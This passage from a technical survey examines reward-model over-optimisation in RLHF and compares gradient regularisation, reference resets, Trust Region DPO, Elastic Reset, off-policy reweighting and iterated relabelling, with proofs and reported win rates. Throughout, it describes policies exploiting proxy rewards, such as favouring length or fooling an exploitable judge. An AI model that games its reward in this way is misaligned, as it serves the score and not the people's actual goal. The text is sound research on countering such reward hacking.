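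The argument that flatness and accuracy go together starts with two similar responses. If true reward changes gradually from one response to another, the two deserve similar scores, so a reward model that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one. A policy at a sharp peak of proxy reward may write many such pairs. Let $P$ be the share of response pairs that lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but differ in score by more than $K$, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which true reward can change with distance. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, when $K$ exceeds $L\delta$, the reward model's loss exceeds that of a perfect one by at least

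$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. If the true rewards of similar responses differ by at most 0.5, and a tenth of all pairs are similar responses whose scores differ by more than 2, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

Although sharp differences in score between similar answers imply errors, a reward model without them can still be inaccurate. The reward model in the earlier answer-length example has no such differences, yet it badly overrates a 600-word answer. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even cause reward hacking if it settled on one of the flat but wrong maxima mentioned earlier. They also prove the link between flat optima and smooth scores only for policies that draw continuous actions from a Gaussian distribution. Language models choose discrete tokens, and it is hard to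 define a suitable distance between two texts.

### Penalising the gradient

If flatness matters, developers can aim for it directly. Gradient regularisation replaces the reference penalty with a charge for steep slopes:

$$\max_{\theta}\ J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is average proxy reward for a policy with weights $\theta$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the charge. Differentiating the squared gradient exactly would be expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues approximate it. They calculate the gradient $g$ of the training loss, move the weights a small distance $\varepsilon g$, and calculate a second gradient $g'$. The update then uses

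$$g + \gamma\,\frac{g'-g}{\varepsilon}$$

The added term is large where the slope changes quickly. Where the slope is constant, $g'$ equals $g$ and the term is zero, so the method does little to counter a bias that grows steadily, such as a preference for length.

The researchers tested it on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the preference data and judged the final answers. They used early stopping in all runs and tuned the strength of each method.

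| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets lost the advantage they had shown on summaries. The researchers repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment twice with newly trained starting policies and reward models. Resets did best only with the most accurate reward model, where their win rate was 42.4%, against 40.2% for gradient regularisation and 38.5% for the fixed penalty. With the two weaker reward models, resets came last of the three methods.

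Gradient regularisation helped most clearly when the judge was exploitable. In the judge-scored mathematics runs described earlier, the larger policy reached 55.5% accuracy and the smaller one 24.2% with a reference penalty, compared with 67.8% and 41.0% with gradient regularisation. When a rule checked the answers, the reference penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, while gradient regularisation raised it to 56.2%. The researchers did not tune the strength of either penalty for these runs, so a better-chosen reference penalty might have narrowed the gap.

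Strong gradient regularisation also lowered the reward model's loss on the policy's responses below its initial value, which neither resets nor a fixed penalty did. This is better evidence for the flatness account than the correlation within a single run, because it shows how the loss changed when the researchers changed the gradient penalty.

Other results fit the account less well. If resets worked mainly by finding flat optima, penalising the gradient directly should give similar gains on summaries. In ablation runs on that task with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, gradient regularisation reached at most 58.4%, compared with 78.1% for resets and 62.2% for a fixed reference. Those were single runs, and differences in training length or tuning may explain part of the gap. Still, flatness is probably not the only reason resets helped.

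### Trust Region DPO and Elastic Reset

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduces Trust Region DPO, which updates the reference policy during DPO training. A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference after a set number of steps, while a soft update blends in a fraction of them, so the reference lags the policy. Both are meant to counter a known fault of DPO, which often lowers the probability of preferred responses along with that of rejected ones.

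On the summarisation task, Trust Region DPO finished within two percentage points of ordinary DPO for all four models that Ackermann and colleagues tested. They speculate that resets help less in DPO because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023, resets the policy instead of the reference. It keeps a running average of the policy's weights. At intervals, it replaces the policy with that average, then restarts the average from the initial policy. Each reset therefore undoes some of the policy's movement, whereas resetting the reference preserves that movement and allows more.

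### Refitting on old labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* combines a moving reference with a retrained reward model, but collects no new labels. After each round, the researchers fit the reward model again to the original comparisons, weighting each pair by how much likelier the current policy $\pi$ is to write it than the original reference policy was:

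$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}$$

A reward model of limited size cannot be accurate on every response, and the weights make it more accurate on those the current policy is likely to produce. The paper proves that, with bounded weights and enough comparisons, the weighted fit approaches the best available reward model for the current policy, whereas an unweighted fit generally does not, however many comparisons it uses.

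The number of comparisons needed can be very large. By a standard rule, dividing the size of a weighted sample by the average squared weight gives the size of an unweighted sample with about as much information. For pairs of responses, that average is $(1+\chi^2)^2$. In the earlier 500-token example, the chi-squared divergence is about 20,000, so the average is about 400 million, and the paper's 278,496 comparisons would carry less information than a single fresh one.

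The researchers therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times rarer then still counts about 90% as much as one whose probability has not changed, so the correction they tested is much weaker than the theorem's.

The full method nevertheless worked well. In the summarisation runs described earlier, its average win rate was 73.6% after three rounds, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. In a single longer run it reached 74.4% after four rounds and 74.9% after five. Three rounds took 653 minutes on eight processors, while ordinary PPO took 549.

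A breakdown from single runs shows that most of the gain came from moving the reference:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed reference | 59.6% |
| PPO with a moving reference and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Moving reference and reweighted reward model, 2 rounds | 68.6% |
| Moving reference and reweighted reward model, 3 rounds | 71.7% |

About two-thirds of the improvement required no change to the reward model. The remaining 4.2 points are hard to distinguish from chance, since results for the same method varied by about two or three points between runs. The stagnation of PPO described earlier was therefore due at least as much to the fixed reference as to the frozen reward model. Weakening the fixed penalty improved PPO but did not match the full method.

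Reweighting also cannot reveal an exploit that appears in none of the original pairs. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tries to use the policy's new responses by continually adapting the reward model to them during PPO. It reports faster training and better performance on an evaluation set.

Preference labels can also be generated automatically from the policy's own answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests one such scheme, which groups ten answers by meaning and treats an answer from the largest group as the winner. The scheme's win rate on summaries averaged 57.1%, lower than ordinary PPO's, and varied widely between runs. Once a policy has learned an exploit, it will produce that exploit often, so agreement among its answers is a poor guide to which answer is better.

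### Iterated RLHF

Iterated RLHF repeats the pipeline with new human comparisons of the current policy's responses, so it is the closest language-model training comes to MORE's refitting. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that reward models tend to be least reliable at high scores, because they were trained on the initial policy's mostly low-scoring responses.

Gao and colleagues used their fitted PPO curve to predict the benefit. With $d$ again the square root of total divergence, suppose $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, with a new reward model every time. One round gains $(d/k)\big(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\ln(d/k)\big)$, so $k$ rounds gain

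$$d\,\big(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\ln d + \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\ln k\big)$$

Gold reward is higher by $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d\ln k$ than after a single round over the same distance, because each round restarts at the steepest part of the curve. In the earlier invented example, where one round peaks at 20 nats with a gold reward of 1.79, four rounds covering the same distance would reach 4.28.

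The prediction assumes that both coefficients are the same in every round and that distances add across rounds, as they do in the Gaussian drift example. Keeping the coefficients constant probably requires about as many useful labels in each round as in the first, since a reward model trained on less data over-optimises sooner. Splitting one annotation budget into $k$ parts would not give the full gain of $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d\ln k$. The formula must also fail for large $k$, because the gain it predicts grows without limit. Gao and colleagues expect it to break down when rounds become too short, but do not know at what point.

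*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested repeated relabelling over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model, and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Most configurations had eight runs.

In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats of divergence and fell below its starting level. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold reward even at high divergence. Pooling the labels from every round worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, but it also quadrupled the data by the fourth round, so this result alone does not show that fresh labels matter. However, reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also prevented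 the collapse, with no more data than in the first round. Labels for recent responses were evidently more useful than the same number of labels for the original policy's responses.

Most of the benefit came within three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the newest one.

The choice of starting policy mattered as much as the labels. Training each policy onward from the last one, as MORE does with its search distribution, led to over-optimisation in the first two rounds, and the policy never recovered. Its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because its responses had lost variety. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had over-optimised badly still did not recover. MORE avoids this problem by refitting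 after every small step, whereas here the policy could over-optimise for thousands of updates before new labels arrived.

### How many new labels are needed

In the earlier example from Zhu and colleagues, a rare worthless response can mislead the reward model by winning its only comparison with a good one. If annotators compared the same two responses 25 times, the worthless one would have less than a 1% chance of winning most of the comparisons.

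The number of pairs annotators must label to get those 25 comparisons depends on which policy generates the responses. With the invented starting probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, only about 2% of sampled pairs contain both the good response and the rare one, so annotators would have to label nearly 1,300 pairs. By the time true reward peaks, the policy generates the rare response 14% of the time, and about 120 pairs are enough. An exploit therefore takes fewer labels to detect and correct as training makes it more common.

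Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use this outside language models. They learn a correction to a faulty hand-written reward. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward, collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and refit the correction. The training loss discourages changes where the original reward already ranks a pair correctly. Where the original reward ranks a pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one.

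They tested the method in simulations of traffic control, insulin dosing and pandemic policy, and in a small grid world, running each three times with simulated preferences. It outperformed divergence-constrained training on the faulty reward, which used no new preferences. In three of the four environments, it was well ahead of every alternative after only two corrections. The method used the reference policy for comparison without keeping the new policy close to it, and even a randomly initialised reference worked.

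Under strong assumptions, including noiseless preferences and comparisons of every relevant pair, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. If it were worse, it would lose the latest comparisons, and the corrected reward would steer the next round away from it. A reference penalty with a frozen reward model has no such correction. However, in the insulin simulation, training against the corrected reward for much longer eventually made performance worse.

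### The update bound between relabellings

Fresh labels cover only the current policy's responses, and the next round of training immediately starts to move the policy away from them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tracked this by comparing the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the mismatch shrank as the policy came to resemble the one whose responses had been labelled, then grew as the policy moved past that point.

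An update bound is useful in RLHF between relabellings, when it can keep the policy where the latest labels still apply. The sub-Gaussian inequality then limits growth in the proxy gap since the last relabelling to $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the divergence from the policy that annotators last judged and $\sigma$ is the sub-Gaussian parameter of the refitted reward model's errors on that policy's responses. Total divergence over a run can become large without the gap growing to match, because each refit can remove error that earlier rounds built up.

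What matters is how far the policy moves between relabellings, which a bound on each gradient update controls only indirectly. In the Gaussian drift example, each update moves the mean by 0.2, and true reward peaks when the mean reaches 5, after a gain of 2.5 points. If the surrogate is refitted to new labels every five updates, the mean moves by 1 between refits, so it can pass the peak by at most 1, which lowers true reward by 0.1 points. If the refits come every 25 updates, the mean can pass the peak by almost 5, which loses nearly the whole gain.

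If the bound is a hundred times tighter, the policy can make ten times as many updates between refits at the same risk, but it still needs about five refits to reach the peak. A tighter bound therefore doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. To use fewer labels, a developer has to let the policy move further between relabellings and accept more error.

A direct way to control that distance is to penalise divergence from the policy whose responses annotators last compared, and to update this reference whenever new labels arrive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* moves its reference for the same reason, but refits the reward model on old labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* collected new labels, but its reference penalty of only 0.0001 was too weak to stop policies that continued from one iteration to the next from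 over-optimising before the next labels came. Neither paper tested what the bound adds by varying how far a policy could move between batches of new labels.

How often to refit is also unclear. The refitting argument favours short rounds, yet both reference resets and off-policy correction worked better with long ones. In the off-policy experiments, this was probably because the researchers restarted the critic after every refit, and it took about 20,000 samples to become accurate again. Waiting longer between refits also lost little in those experiments, because no new human judgements were arriving.
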